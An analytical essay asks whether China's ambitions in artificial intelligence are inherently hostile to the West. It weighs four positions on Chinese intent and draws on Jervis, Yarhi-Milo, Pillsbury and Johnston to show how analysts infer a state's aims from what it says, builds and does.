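# Are China's goals in artificial intelligence hostile to the West? How analysts judge intent from plans, programmes and conduct

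## The claim, its rivals and the background needed to judge them

China has the world's second most capable artificial intelligence (AI) industry, after the United States, and its government has planned since 2017 to lead the field by 2030. Governments and analysts disagree about how far this ambition threatens Western countries. Some believe the threat is inherent because China's culture, its values or its system of one-party rule give it hostile aims whatever other states do. The historian Arthur Herman argues a strong version of this view in an essay for the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank. According to Herman, all Chinese research on AI serves one goal, global hegemony, and the Chinese Communist Party intends to replace liberal societies with its own "totalitarian template". He thinks that the Soviet Union at times wanted something similar but never had the science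 or wealth to achieve it, and that China has both.

The claim matters most for whether agreements with China on AI are worth seeking. If China's leaders would pursue the same ends however the West behaved, they would sign limits only to slow their rivals. Herman therefore treats hopes for international restraints as illusory. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes a narrower argument from Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their companies' lead, because beyond that point projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them.

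In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Seventeen Democratic senators had just urged Trump to go further and seek common rules for testing advanced systems (IANS, *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*, 2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents had also agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement after the talks included that promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. People who believe China is inherently hostile will think the promise worthless, while those who think the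 two countries mainly frighten each other may see it as a useful first step.

Even proof of hostility would not rule out an agreement on AI. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that a pact could rest on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, without trust. The Cold War offers some support for this. Washington and Moscow signed nuclear treaties from 1963 onwards while each saw the other's system as a menace, and from the 1970s they used satellites to check compliance. So if China were inherently hostile, that would be a strong reason not to rely on its word, but a much weaker one to reject limits that outsiders can verify. How well anyone could verify limits on AI is a separate and largely technical problem.

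### Four positions

When American politicians call China an adversary in AI, they may mean any of several things. Senator Ted Cruz said in September 2026 that if there are going to be killer robots, they had better be American ones (CBS News, *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*). Someone could agree with Cruz while believing that China wants to rule the world, wants Taiwan, or is as frightened as the United States is. There are at least four positions on China's intent.

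Herman holds that China's hostility is inherent, meaning that its cause lies inside China and Western policy cannot change it. The most careful version of this view rests more on institutions than on culture. The economist Xu Chenggang, whose book Steve Tsang of the SOAS China Institute in London discussed in the Taipei Times in May 2026, argues that imperial China left behind a centralised, hierarchical bureaucracy and a weak tradition of property rights, and that these made the country receptive to communist rule and keep reproducing it. His argument supports inherent hostility only with the further assumption that such a state cannot live safely beside free societies. Herman relies heavily on that assumption. Much of the evidence in Herman's essay concerns surveillance inside China, above all of the Uighurs, a Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region, and Herman presents their treatment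 as a preview of what Beijing intends for everyone else. A government's repression of its own people is some reason to fear it, but does not show what it wants from other countries.

Another view, strategic rivalry by design, is that China's leaders have chosen to displace the United States. Tsang holds a similar view, arguing that Xi has a clear strategy to surpass the United States and remake the global order on China's terms, and that the strategy is not a reaction to anything Washington does. Tsang's position is close to Herman's because it traces the strategy to the Party's pursuit of total control at home, but Tsang denies that any of this was inevitable. Tsang argues that Xi became heir apparent in 2007 because a rival faction thought it could control him, and that the Party elite turned against Bo Xilai, another ambitious leader with a taste for Maoist politics. If the strategy was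 one leader's choice, a later leader could drop it.

Strategic rivalry can also be bounded, meaning that China's government mostly wants to stay in power, keep the economy growing and get its way in its own region, and collides with the United States over particular goals such as Taiwan or advanced chips. The journalist Jim VandeHei comes nearest to this view on AI in *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026), which describes a leadership preoccupied with spreading AI through the domestic economy in forms it can monitor and steer. VandeHei connects much of this to weakness: a shrinking and ageing population, youth unemployment of 19 per cent, a five-year housing slump and inferior chips. But the article fits the view only partly, because VandeHei also writes that both governments expect the country with the most powerful AI to set global standards and to prevail economically and militarily in the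 coming decades. A government that believes this has a motive to compete well beyond its own region.

Finally, the two countries may be caught in a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other less safe, so both arm though neither wants conflict. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, written during Trump's first term, described the relationship this way and warned that AI in weapons would make the dilemma worse, since each side would hide more of its work to gain an advantage. Events in 2026 fit this description fairly well. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named the American models Claude and GPT as tools that could help attackers find and exploit software flaws, according to DT Next. Bessent said much the same of "dangerous" Chinese models. When Amodei proposed slowing AI development and urged Washington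 to try to negotiate limits with Beijing, Chinese state media called the proposal part of a quiet cold war, as The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации* reported. This evidence is only suggestive, because a government with aggressive aims would also have reason to complain of encirclement.

"Adversarial" therefore means something different in each case, and the positions lead to different expectations about AI.

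| Position | What "adversarial" means | What to expect in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent hostility | China would work against democracies even if they left it alone | Control and military advantage outrank commerce throughout; Western restraint changes nothing; China exploits any limits it signs |
| Strategic rivalry by design | China's leaders have chosen to take America's place | Heavy spending to overtake the United States at the frontier and to set world standards; China accepts only limits that leave this effort intact |
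| Bounded strategic rivalry | The two states want incompatible things on certain issues | Most effort goes to industry, services and policing at home; military work centres on Taiwan and nearby seas; bargains are possible elsewhere |
| Security dilemma | Each state arms because it fears the other | Chinese military projects and chip programmes grow in response to American moves, and the reverse; limits that both can check reduce the effort on both sides |

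The positions overlap. Two states with a real quarrel over Taiwan can also misread each other's defensive measures, and an analyst might reasonably accept the bounded view for the 2010s and rivalry by design for the years since. Under all four positions, China would be expected to build military AI and try to end its dependence on American chips, so the existence of such programmes is weak evidence for any one position over the others.

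### Who makes Chinese AI policy

China's AI industry operates within a fairly loose hierarchy, though Herman calls it "centralized and regimented" in contrast to a scattered American industry. Analysts call the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs the party-state. The Politburo Standing Committee, the top body, consists of seven men led by Xi as general secretary and sets the overall direction. Party commissions on particular subjects, such as the Central Science and Technology Commission created in 2023, supervise the work below.

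The State Council, China's cabinet, turns the direction into national plans, and the ministries fill in the detail. The National Development and Reform Commission handles economic planning, the Ministry of Science and Technology handles research, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles manufacturing and telecoms. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which is also a Party office, regulates online content and the chatbots that produce it. Analysts' readings of a ministry's output can depend on the position they started from. In January 2024 Jin Zhuanglong, then the industry minister, listed four targets for the year, all for upgrading old industries or fostering new ones, with AI as an aid. Herman quotes the list and comments that every item has military applications, but the same is true of most industrial policy in any country.

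Provinces and cities then write their own plans and pay for much of the work through subsidies, investment funds and cheap land or computing power. Local leaders' careers depend partly on meeting targets from above, so they have reason to join any national campaign enthusiastically and to relabel existing projects to fit it. A large total for "AI spending" may therefore reflect local ambition as much as orders from Beijing.

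Companies build nearly all of China's leading models. They include giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (also called Zhipu). These companies compete for customers. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's six leading AI companies together take in only about a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is outside this chain. It answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs on the Party's behalf, rather than to the State Council. Its Academy of Military Science works on doctrine for AI and autonomous systems. The PLA also buys from private firms, including the camera maker Hikvision. A policy called military-civil fusion encourages civilian and military bodies to share technology, people and facilities.

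Chinese official texts differ greatly in force. Laws passed by the National People's Congress, State Council regulations and ministry rules bind companies. The 2023 rules on generative AI require firms whose public chatbots could sway opinion to pass a security assessment. Plans mainly bind officials, who must find money and meet targets. Even the most senior plan, the Five-Year Plan, separates binding targets from ones the government expects to reach. Xi's speeches and Party congress reports guide every official but seldom specify what anyone must do. Analysts call a document or speech authoritative when it carries the leadership's approval. Articles that scholars or PLA officers publish in their own names lack that standing, although Western writers often quote them as policy.

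Herman claims that under Chinese law anything private companies develop in AI automatically belongs to the PLA. He cites no statute, and China's published laws contain no such general transfer. However, the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property, with compensation. A Chinese AI company would find it very hard to refuse the army. That is a serious concern, but what the party-state could demand of a firm does not establish what the firm is working on now or why.

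### From AlphaGo to late 2026

The present contest goes back to March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game go before more than 280 million mostly Chinese viewers. In May 2017 it beat China's champion, Ke Jie, in a match that Chinese censors barred websites from streaming live. Two months later the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones at lower cost, and the American chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. The State Council launched AI+, a programme to spread AI through the economy and government,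 in August 2025, and the 15th Five-Year Plan followed in March 2026. In November 2026 Washington tightened its controls again, this time on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

In late 2026 the best public Chinese models trail the best American ones by about three to seven months, although DeepSeek's success persuaded many people that China had caught up. The low figure comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which covers models whose trained parameters anyone can download. On 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led that group with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts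 Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking skills.

The race looks almost level on other measures. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the top models at 2.7 per cent, Caixin Global (2026) reported, and in October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. These figures compare test scores, and a small difference in score can take months to close. The size of the gap also depends on the test. When Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, rebuilt its index in October so that 60 per cent of it rested on private questions or held-out answers, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, which would make the followers look closer than they are. *Beijing’s AI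 ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that by late November the leading American model stood at 65 on that index and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. It also reported an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months as chip controls start to have an effect.

Public releases probably understate the American lead, since US companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead to account for this. It also cites an estimate that the top American labs have roughly 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, which would by itself give them a lead of about 13 months. The same estimate assumes that Chinese developers make up half of the lead through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If so, an American slowdown would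 also slow China, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. The article concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies without first reaching an agreement with Beijing.

Few people in Washington seem to reason this way. On a visit there, Qian met several people who wanted a bigger lead over China before any slowdown, but nobody Qian asked seemed to have a clear idea of how big the lead should be. Qian attributes the anxiety more to perceived threat than to any benchmark, and says people often mistake the ambitions in Chinese policy documents for achievements.

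## How analysts infer what a state intends

Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can observe its intentions, so analysts infer them from evidence that usually allows several readings. In The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions*, written in about 2019, Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University divides this evidence into what a state says, what it builds and what it does. He wrote it after several bold claims about China's long-term goals, including Michael Pillsbury's 2015 book *The Hundred-Year Marathon*, which described a Chinese plan to overtake the United States by 2049. Wuthnow was mainly concerned with how anyone could know whether Pillsbury was right.

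### What a state says, builds and does

Authoritative texts reveal the leadership's priorities but often lack detail. Xi's report to the 2017 Party congress set military goals for 2020, 2035 and the middle of the century, by which time China should have "world-class forces". Wuthnow notes that this could mean modern equipment, the ability to beat the United States in a regional war, or the ability to operate all over the world, and that the leaders themselves may not have decided which. The 2017 plan's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 is similarly open to interpretation. Some texts also support opposing readings. In the early 1990s, Deng Xiaoping famously advised China to hide its capabilities and bide its time, but the next four characters of his advice are an instruction to "do something".

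Official statements are also written for people other than the officials who must carry them out. The 2017 report declared China's resolve to defeat Taiwanese independence, but that message may have been meant for nationalists at home as much as for Taipei. Official texts also go out of date. An analyst in 1975 could hardly have predicted China's goals for 1985, because Deng began to open the economy in 1978. Writing by Chinese scholars and officers can help analysts interpret a vague slogan or show that a debate is still open, but outsiders struggle to tell well-informed authors from those who merely publish a lot.

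What a state builds is harder to fake, and researchers can discover much of it with patience. John Costello and Joe McReynolds worked out the structure of a new Chinese force for space and cyber warfare largely from tender documents posted online. But states build things for many reasons besides strategy. Wuthnow suggests that competition for funding has led China's navy to stress distant missions that need aircraft carriers, its air force to acquire long-range bombers, and its army to insist on its own importance in any war over Taiwan. The Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, served partly to keep construction firms busy. The same motives probably operate in AI, where an officer seeking money for an ordinary logistics system has good reason to describe it as intelligent. Secrecy is not conclusive evidence of intent either, since the Chinese military may be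 hiding weaknesses as well as strengths.

Conduct can also mislead, though it seems the most telling evidence. A near-collision at sea may be the work of a reckless crew. Some assertive acts are responses to what others did, as when China punished South Korean businesses in 2017 because Seoul was preparing to host an American missile defence system. Wuthnow contrasts this with China's construction of military bases on reclaimed land in the Spratly Islands, in the South China Sea, which looks carefully planned even though Beijing calls it defensive. He also counts restraint as evidence. China could quickly have removed the Philippine marines stationed on Second Thomas Shoal but had not done so. In 2017 Chinese engineers stopped building a road at Doklam, on territory that Bhutan claims, after Indian troops intervened. Wuthnow reads this as a tactical retreat by a government that wanted India's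 goodwill on other matters, so it is weak evidence of whether China will try again.

Analysts can judge intent more reliably by checking one kind of evidence against another. In 2015 Xi promised not to militarise the Spratlys, but satellite images soon showed that China was doing so. Analysts could likewise compare China's threats against Taiwan with its shipbuilding, which in 2019 showed no great expansion of the landing fleet that an invasion would need. Such checks are harder in AI, because a satellite image of a data centre does not show whether its computers are training a shopping assistant or planning air strikes.

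### Diagnostic evidence and costly signals

Most of these difficulties arise because a government with modest aims might well have produced the same evidence. Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more likely to appear under one explanation than under its rival. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, expresses this as a calculation. An analyst starts with the odds that a state is hostile and multiplies them by the ratio of the evidence's probability if the state is hostile to its probability if the state is not. If the ratio is close to one, the evidence barely changes the odds, however alarming it sounds.

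Suppose an analyst thinks a state is equally likely to be hostile or not, then reads its boast that it will lead the world in some technology. If 95 per cent of hostile states and 90 per cent of non-hostile ones make such boasts, hostile states are about 1.06 times as likely to make them, and the analyst's belief in hostility rises from 50 per cent to about 51. If the analyst instead learns of an act that half of hostile states commit but only a tenth of the others do, hostile states are five times as likely to commit it, and the belief rises to about 83 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

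| What the analyst finds | Probability if hostile | Probability if not hostile | Belief in hostility, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boast | 95% | 90% | about 51% |
| No boast | 5% | 10% | about 33% |
| The act | 50% | 10% | about 83% |
| No act | 50% | 90% | about 36% |

On these figures, the absence of a boast would be far more informative than a boast, because nearly every state boasts. The absence of the act is also evidence, though weaker than its presence. Analysts who collect only incriminating items will miss both kinds of absence.

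The conclusion also depends on how likely the analyst thought hostile intent was to begin with. A sceptic who began at 10 per cent would reach only about 36 per cent after learning of the act, while someone who began at 90 per cent would reach 98. Two careful people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about China. Analysts can also overcount repeated statements. Ten independent boasts would together raise belief from 50 to about 63 per cent, but if nine provinces copy their language from one national plan, the evidence is closer to a single boast.

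The example is also simpler than the real problem because it treats all hostile states as alike. The act might distinguish an expansionist state from a frightened one without showing whether the cause is its system of government or its current leader's choices. To distinguish inherent hostility from strategic rivalry, an analyst would need to see how China behaves when other countries hold back or when its own leadership changes, and both are rare.

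Scholars of international relations call an act or promise a costly signal when a state with the opposite aims would lose too much by faking it. The state may use up resources it cannot recover, or make a commitment that limits its later choices. Ordinary reassurances are "cheap talk", since peaceful and aggressive governments can both give them easily. A promise to keep a human involved in major military decisions, for example, is easy to make. Letting foreign inspectors into the data centres that train military models would be a much better signal, because a government planning to cheat would have a lot to lose. Heavy spending does not by itself reveal a state's intent. China spends enormous sums on advanced chips, but all four positions on its intent predict this.

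### How governments have judged their rivals

Governments seldom weigh evidence so neatly. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013) examined how leaders and intelligence agencies judged an adversary's long-term aims in three cases: American assessments of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and during Ronald Reagan's second term, and British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s. She used interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. She checked whether opinions shifted when the adversary's forces changed or when it took action at some sacrifice to itself. She then looked at the reasons officials gave for their views.

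Carter's advisers disagreed almost from the start about how to interpret the same Soviet conduct. When Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia in early 1978, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, thought this was part of a larger plan. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought Moscow was taking an opportunity. Carter sided with neither until December 1979, when the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan convinced him that Soviet aims were expansionist. Yarhi-Milo attributes the change partly to the scale of the invasion and partly to Carter's feeling of personal betrayal, because he believed he had reached an understanding with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, at a summit six months before. Vance still thought the Soviet motive was mainly defensive. None of the three men relied on the Soviet military build-up to explain his view of Soviet intentions, although it would have helped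 Brzezinski's case.

The pattern recurred at the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted deeper cuts in medium-range missiles than the Americans had to make, withdrew from Afghanistan and proposed contested elections. By mid-1988 Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had concluded that Soviet aims had changed. Reagan also gave great weight to his liking for Gorbachev, whom he had met at four summits. Caspar Weinberger, defence secretary until late 1987, considered the concessions and did not change his mind. In Britain, Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and got the impression that he was a man who "could be relied upon when he had given his word". Robert Vansittart of the Foreign Office had started with a darker view of Germany and had been warning of its ambitions since 1934, based on Hitler's writings and German speeches and broadcasts.

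American intelligence agencies judged differently, inferring Soviet aims mainly from missiles, forces and the military balance, which they knew how to measure. They treated Gorbachev's concessions as tactics and did not revise their view of Soviet goals until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan and Shultz had revised theirs. Britain's military chiefs likewise judged the danger of war by Germany's readiness for it, and in April 1938 they thought Germany would not be ready before January 1942. Yarhi-Milo also found that some of the American reasoning was circular. Analysts assumed something about Soviet intentions to estimate future forces, then used those estimates as evidence of intentions.

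Yarhi-Milo's study does not show which method works better. Personal impressions misled Chamberlain, while Reagan's look much sounder in hindsight. She chose not to ask who was right, since that would require knowing what the Soviet and German leaders intended at the time. Even hindsight may not settle the question, because scholars have long disagreed about whether the Soviet Union wanted to overturn the international order or only to be secure. Kim (2020) takes this disagreement as a sign that no clear criterion separates a benign state from an aggressive one. Yarhi-Milo's cases also all concern Western democracies judging dictatorships, so they cannot show whether Beijing judges Washington in the same way.

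Still, her findings suggest what to expect from Western judgements of Chinese AI. Agencies will probably rely on what they can count, such as chips, data centres, patents and PLA contracts, which measure capability much better than purpose. Presidents will put more trust in their impressions of Xi from meeting him. People who already think China is hostile will tend to treat an agreement on AI as a trick or a sign of economic weakness, as Weinberger treated Gorbachev's concessions. People with milder views will tend to take it as proof of good faith. The circular reasoning could also recur. An analyst who assumes that China hides its best military systems will estimate its capabilities as high, and the estimate will then seem to confirm that China is preparing for something.

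### Misperception and the security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis had earlier explained why evidence so rarely settles such disputes. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), he argued that policymakers tend to fit new information into their existing beliefs, especially when the information is ambiguous. He cited an experiment in which people took longer to recognise playing cards with the wrong colour for their suit, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards. But Jervis did not think this habit simply irrational, because a scientist or diplomat who gave up a theory at each awkward observation would get nowhere. Churchill's view of Hitler happened to be correct, but Jervis argued that he was no more open-minded than Chamberlain, since both men fitted each German action to a view they already held.

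Jervis argued that Hitler's announcement of his aims in *Mein Kampf* does not make another aggressor more likely to publish its plans, and may make it less likely. This weakens the common argument, which draws on the 1930s, that the West should take Chinese plans literally because few people listened to Hitler.

Jervis also proposed that governments usually see others as more hostile, centralised and coordinated than they are. Each government knows about its own quarrels and blunders but sees only the results of the other side's, so it assumes those results were planned. Governments also tend to take credit when a rival does what they want and to blame the rival's nature when it does not. These tendencies could make China's AI policy look more like a single hostile design than it is, since outsiders see the national slogan more easily than the bargaining among ministries, provinces and companies.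 These were hypotheses, though, and Jervis noted that it may be sensible to err towards suspicion if misplaced trust would do more harm than an unnecessary arms race. How far that holds for AI depends on how dangerous one thinks the race itself would be.

The security dilemma can arise without misperception, though misperception makes it worse. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to protect its shipping, but the same fleet could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the British meant to do with it. When Germany built up its own navy, the British correctly saw it as aimed at them. Neither government could make itself safer at sea without making the other less safe.

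The severity of the dilemma depends partly on how much a state would lose by trusting a rival that then cheated. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme believed the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. Similarly, people who disagree about pausing AI often disagree about how much harm a Chinese lead of a few months could do.

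The dilemma's severity also depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether states can tell the two apart. Jervis thought that a clear difference between offensive and defensive weapons would nearly abolish the dilemma. A state that wanted only safety could buy forts and fixed guns, and its neighbours would recognise it as peaceful. They would have warning if it began to buy offensive weapons, and states could agree to ban weapons useful mainly for attack. In practice, many weapons serve both purposes. Egypt, for example, could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive.

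Intent is also hard to infer from dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Jervis observed that railways and ports alarm a neighbour most when they have no commercial value, because only a military purpose can then explain them. AI nearly always has commercial value. Software that recognises objects in images can sort parcels or pick targets, and a model that finds flaws in computer code can be used to repair them or to break in. A peaceful China would therefore build much of the same AI as an aggressive one, so Western governments could not recognise it as peaceful or count on much warning if its aims changed. Chinese officials face the same problem in judging American AI. Analysts can probably learn more from particular uses, such as a system designed to guide an amphibious assault, than from the underlying technology.

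None of this shows that China and the United States are caught in a security dilemma. In 1968 Jervis criticised writers who had explained the Cold War as a spiral of mutual fear for assuming, with little or no evidence, that the Soviet Union was basically a status quo power, one broadly content with the existing order. Advocates of deterrence disagreed with these writers mainly about Soviet intentions. Jervis's objection also applies to anyone who calls Chinese military AI defensive merely because American pressure could explain it.

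### Capabilities and the planner's reply

Andrew Scobell of Georgetown University and Kai He of Griffith University argue in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong* (2026) that Washington habitually overestimates China's ambitions. In their view, American analysts measure what China can do and then assume it wants as much as those capabilities would permit. They would have analysts ask what Beijing regards as its core interests, what it thinks threatens them, and how it tries to counter those threats. Scobell and He think the leadership cares most about keeping the Party in power and the country united, and sees the United States as the main danger to both.

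Scobell and He offer two cases. In April 2025 the Trump administration imposed tariffs of 125 per cent on Chinese goods, expecting an economy so dependent on exports to give way. Beijing retaliated with its own tariffs and restrictions on rare earths because, they argue, the Party could not risk looking weak before its own public. On Taiwan, they think Washington makes the opposite mistake, treating a huge military build-up as preparation for an invasion, often dated to 2027, although Beijing would much rather wear the island down by pressure short of war. They add that Chinese leaders make the same mistake when they infer American intentions from American military power and alliances.

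The argument is convincing as a criticism of method, but its account of China is less secure because it relies a good deal on official texts, including a national security white paper of May 2025. Scobell and He sensibly recommend comparing what Beijing tells foreigners with what it tells its own officials. But an expansionist government would also describe its strategy as "active defence" to both audiences, so the phrase is weak evidence of intent. A defensive motive can still be harmful. Jervis pointed out that a government that fears the spread of foreign ideas may interfere in other countries' politics for its own safety, as the Austrian statesman Metternich did in the Italian states after 1815. A Party that regards free societies as a standing threat could behave much as Herman expects, though out of fear. The motive would matter if reassurance could reduce that fear.

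A military planner's simpler reply to Scobell and He is that intentions can change faster than forces. A new leader can adopt new aims within months, while a rival may need a decade to build the ships and aircraft to oppose them. Jervis accepted this premise because no government can bind its successors. Scobell and He accept it too, and think that if China gained control of Taiwan, its leaders might turn to dominating the nearby seas and perhaps the western Pacific. On this reasoning, the United States should prepare for what China could do, regardless of what it wants today.

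This argument is a reasonable case for taking precautions, but it is not evidence that China is hostile now. It also fits badly with the claim that China is inherently hostile, because it assumes that China's aims can change. Chinese planners can apply the same reasoning to the United States, and if both sides do so without limit, they will produce the arms race that each was trying to guard against.

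AI alters the planner's calculation somewhat, because part of a state's AI capability can change as fast as its intentions. Engineers might adapt a civilian model for military use in weeks or months, although the armed forces would still have to test it and train people to use it. Chips, power stations and data centres take much longer to acquire. Foreign governments would therefore probably get more warning from watching hardware than software, but they still could not tell from a growing stock of hardware what China meant to do with it.

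## Chinese culture, values and public opinion as evidence of hostility

The planner's argument assumes that a government's aims can change quickly. Writers who explain Chinese strategy by culture think China's aims have hardly changed, because those aims come from a tradition much older than the Communist Party. If so, outsiders could study China's history and classics to learn what it wants, and the vagueness of its current AI plans would matter less. But these writers disagree about whether the tradition teaches patience and deceit or a dislike of war.

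### The hundred-year marathon

Pillsbury's *The Hundred-Year Marathon* makes the best-known case that China is deceitful. Pillsbury, a former Pentagon official who urged military ties with Beijing in the 1970s, attributes the supposed plan to overtake the United States to hardliners, or "hawks", who he says have steered China since 1949. According to the Hudson Institute's *Author Debriefing*, the book is based on his decades of contact with hawks in China's military and intelligence agencies and on his translations of their writings. It still has readers in government, and the US Air Force secretary put it on a reading list in 2026.

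Pillsbury says the hawks take their methods from the Warring States period, when rival kingdoms fought for centuries until one of them unified China in 221 BC. Under these methods, a weaker state should lull the stronger one into complacency, win over its advisers, avoid encirclement and watch for changes in *shi*, roughly the momentum of events. On this view, the Chinese reformers who tell American visitors how much they admire the United States are helping to deceive those visitors. An offer to cooperate on AI safety would presumably be part of the deception.

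The China analyst Peter Mattis thought Pillsbury's broad concerns were sensible but his evidence was careless. *A Shaky Case for Chinese Deception* (Mattis, 2015) examines the claim that Mao Zedong lured President Richard Nixon into friendship, partly through border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969 and two nuclear tests near the Soviet border. But Nixon had already argued in print in 1967 against leaving China outside "the family of nations", and he ordered a review of China policy in February 1969, before the clashes began. China had only one nuclear test site, so the location of the tests could hardly have been a message.

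Pillsbury also contrasts two Chinese "defectors". He says one gave accurate warnings, while the other, "Ms. Green", misled Washington with reassuring reports. Mattis identifies her as Katrina Leung, an FBI informant who had lived in the United States since 1972 and had never been a Chinese official, so her failure to recognise secret Chinese documents proves little. Mattis also doubts that analysts at the CIA and other agencies would have based their view of China on FBI reports.

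The historical parallels are even weaker evidence. One defector told Pillsbury that the hawks saw China's position in the story of King Goujian, who endured years of humiliation under a rival before destroying him. Pillsbury's contacts in China confirmed that the story was popular. John Sullivan, a former US Army specialist on China, replies in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Hundred-Year Marathon* that the story is about as well known in China as David and Goliath is in the West. A peaceful leadership would be almost as likely to cite it as an aggressive one, so citing it is little evidence of hostility. Pillsbury also says that the *Stratagems of the Warring States* has never appeared in English, which he takes as a sign of concealment, but Sullivan points to several translations.

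The historian Arthur Waldron was less critical. In a review of Pillsbury's *The Hundred-Year Marathon*, also titled *The Hundred-Year Marathon*, he called the book popular rather than academic but "by and large accurate" (Waldron 2015). The Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston took the opposite view in *Shaky Foundations*, a 2019 article on the intellectual basis of Trump's China policy. Wuthnow cites the article among several critiques that found Pillsbury's evidence flawed and inadequate.

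Even with better sources, the theory would be hard to test. It treats friendly Chinese statements as deception and hostile ones as candour, so almost anything a Chinese official says will confirm it. It also requires the hawks to be guarding a secret plan even though, in Pillsbury's own account, they have enough political backing to speak freely. China's government does sometimes deceive, as it did over the Spratly Islands, but analysts could show that without appealing to ancient texts. Some of Pillsbury's material fits the security dilemma better than it fits his theory. He lists "Seven Fears" behind Chinese strategy, including an American blockade, air strikes on the mainland and the break-up of the country. A government with those fears might well hide its strength even if it had no ancient plan for supremacy.

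### The Confucian tradition and the Ming dynasty

Chinese officials often describe their tradition as peaceful. Confucian thinkers condemned wars of aggression and ranked civil virtues above military ones. Many Western scholars, citing the Great Wall and the lack of an overseas empire, have concluded that imperial China fought mainly to defend itself. Chinese officials often cite the admiral Zheng He, whose fleets reached East Africa in the fifteenth century without founding colonies, though they did fight in Sumatra and Sri Lanka.

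Johnston tested this account in *Cultural Realism* (1995). He asked whether China had a strategic culture, meaning a stable set of preferences about when and how to use force, and whether it affected what rulers did. He first analysed the argument of each text in the Seven Military Classics, a collection from 1083 that includes Sun Zi's *Art of War* and formed the basis of the imperial military examinations. He looked at which strategies each text ranked highest and whether the seven agreed. He then did the same with the policy papers that officials of the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) sent to the throne about the Mongols on the northern frontier.

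Johnston found that the texts consistently treat war as a normal part of human affairs, the enemy as a mortal threat and force as an effective answer. He called this outlook "parabellum", from the Latin for "prepare for war". It ranks attack first, ideally before the enemy strikes, then fixed defences, then conciliation. Rulers were also expected to be flexible, which in practice meant attacking when they were strong and building walls or buying peace when they were not. In his view, officials used Confucian language about virtue mostly to justify decisions they had reached on other grounds.

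Johnston's China is no gentler than other powers, but its outlook closely resembles Western realpolitik, the pursuit of power and security with little regard for ideals. This supports neither Pillsbury nor the Confucian account. Because the same preferences persisted while China's circumstances changed, Johnston argued that officials learned them and passed them on. Officials can also unlearn such preferences, at least partly, and his later book *Social States* argued that taking part in international institutions had made Chinese diplomacy more cooperative. He cited China's decision in 1996 to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests, which limited its own much smaller arsenal more than the American one.

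The historian Joseph Esherick, reviewing *Cultural Realism* for the *Journal of Asian Studies*, admired its rigour but had doubts about Johnston's method. He noticed that Johnston tended to treat any advice to show restraint as a response to military weakness. But Chinese rulers might have kept their armies weak because they disliked war, in which case the weakness would be evidence of a peaceful culture. Esherick also found that Johnston counted attacks on Mongols who were already raiding Ming territory as "offensive" uses of force. Such attacks fall under what Johnston, like the modern PLA, called "active defence", so whether Ming strategy looks aggressive depends partly on how those attacks are classified.

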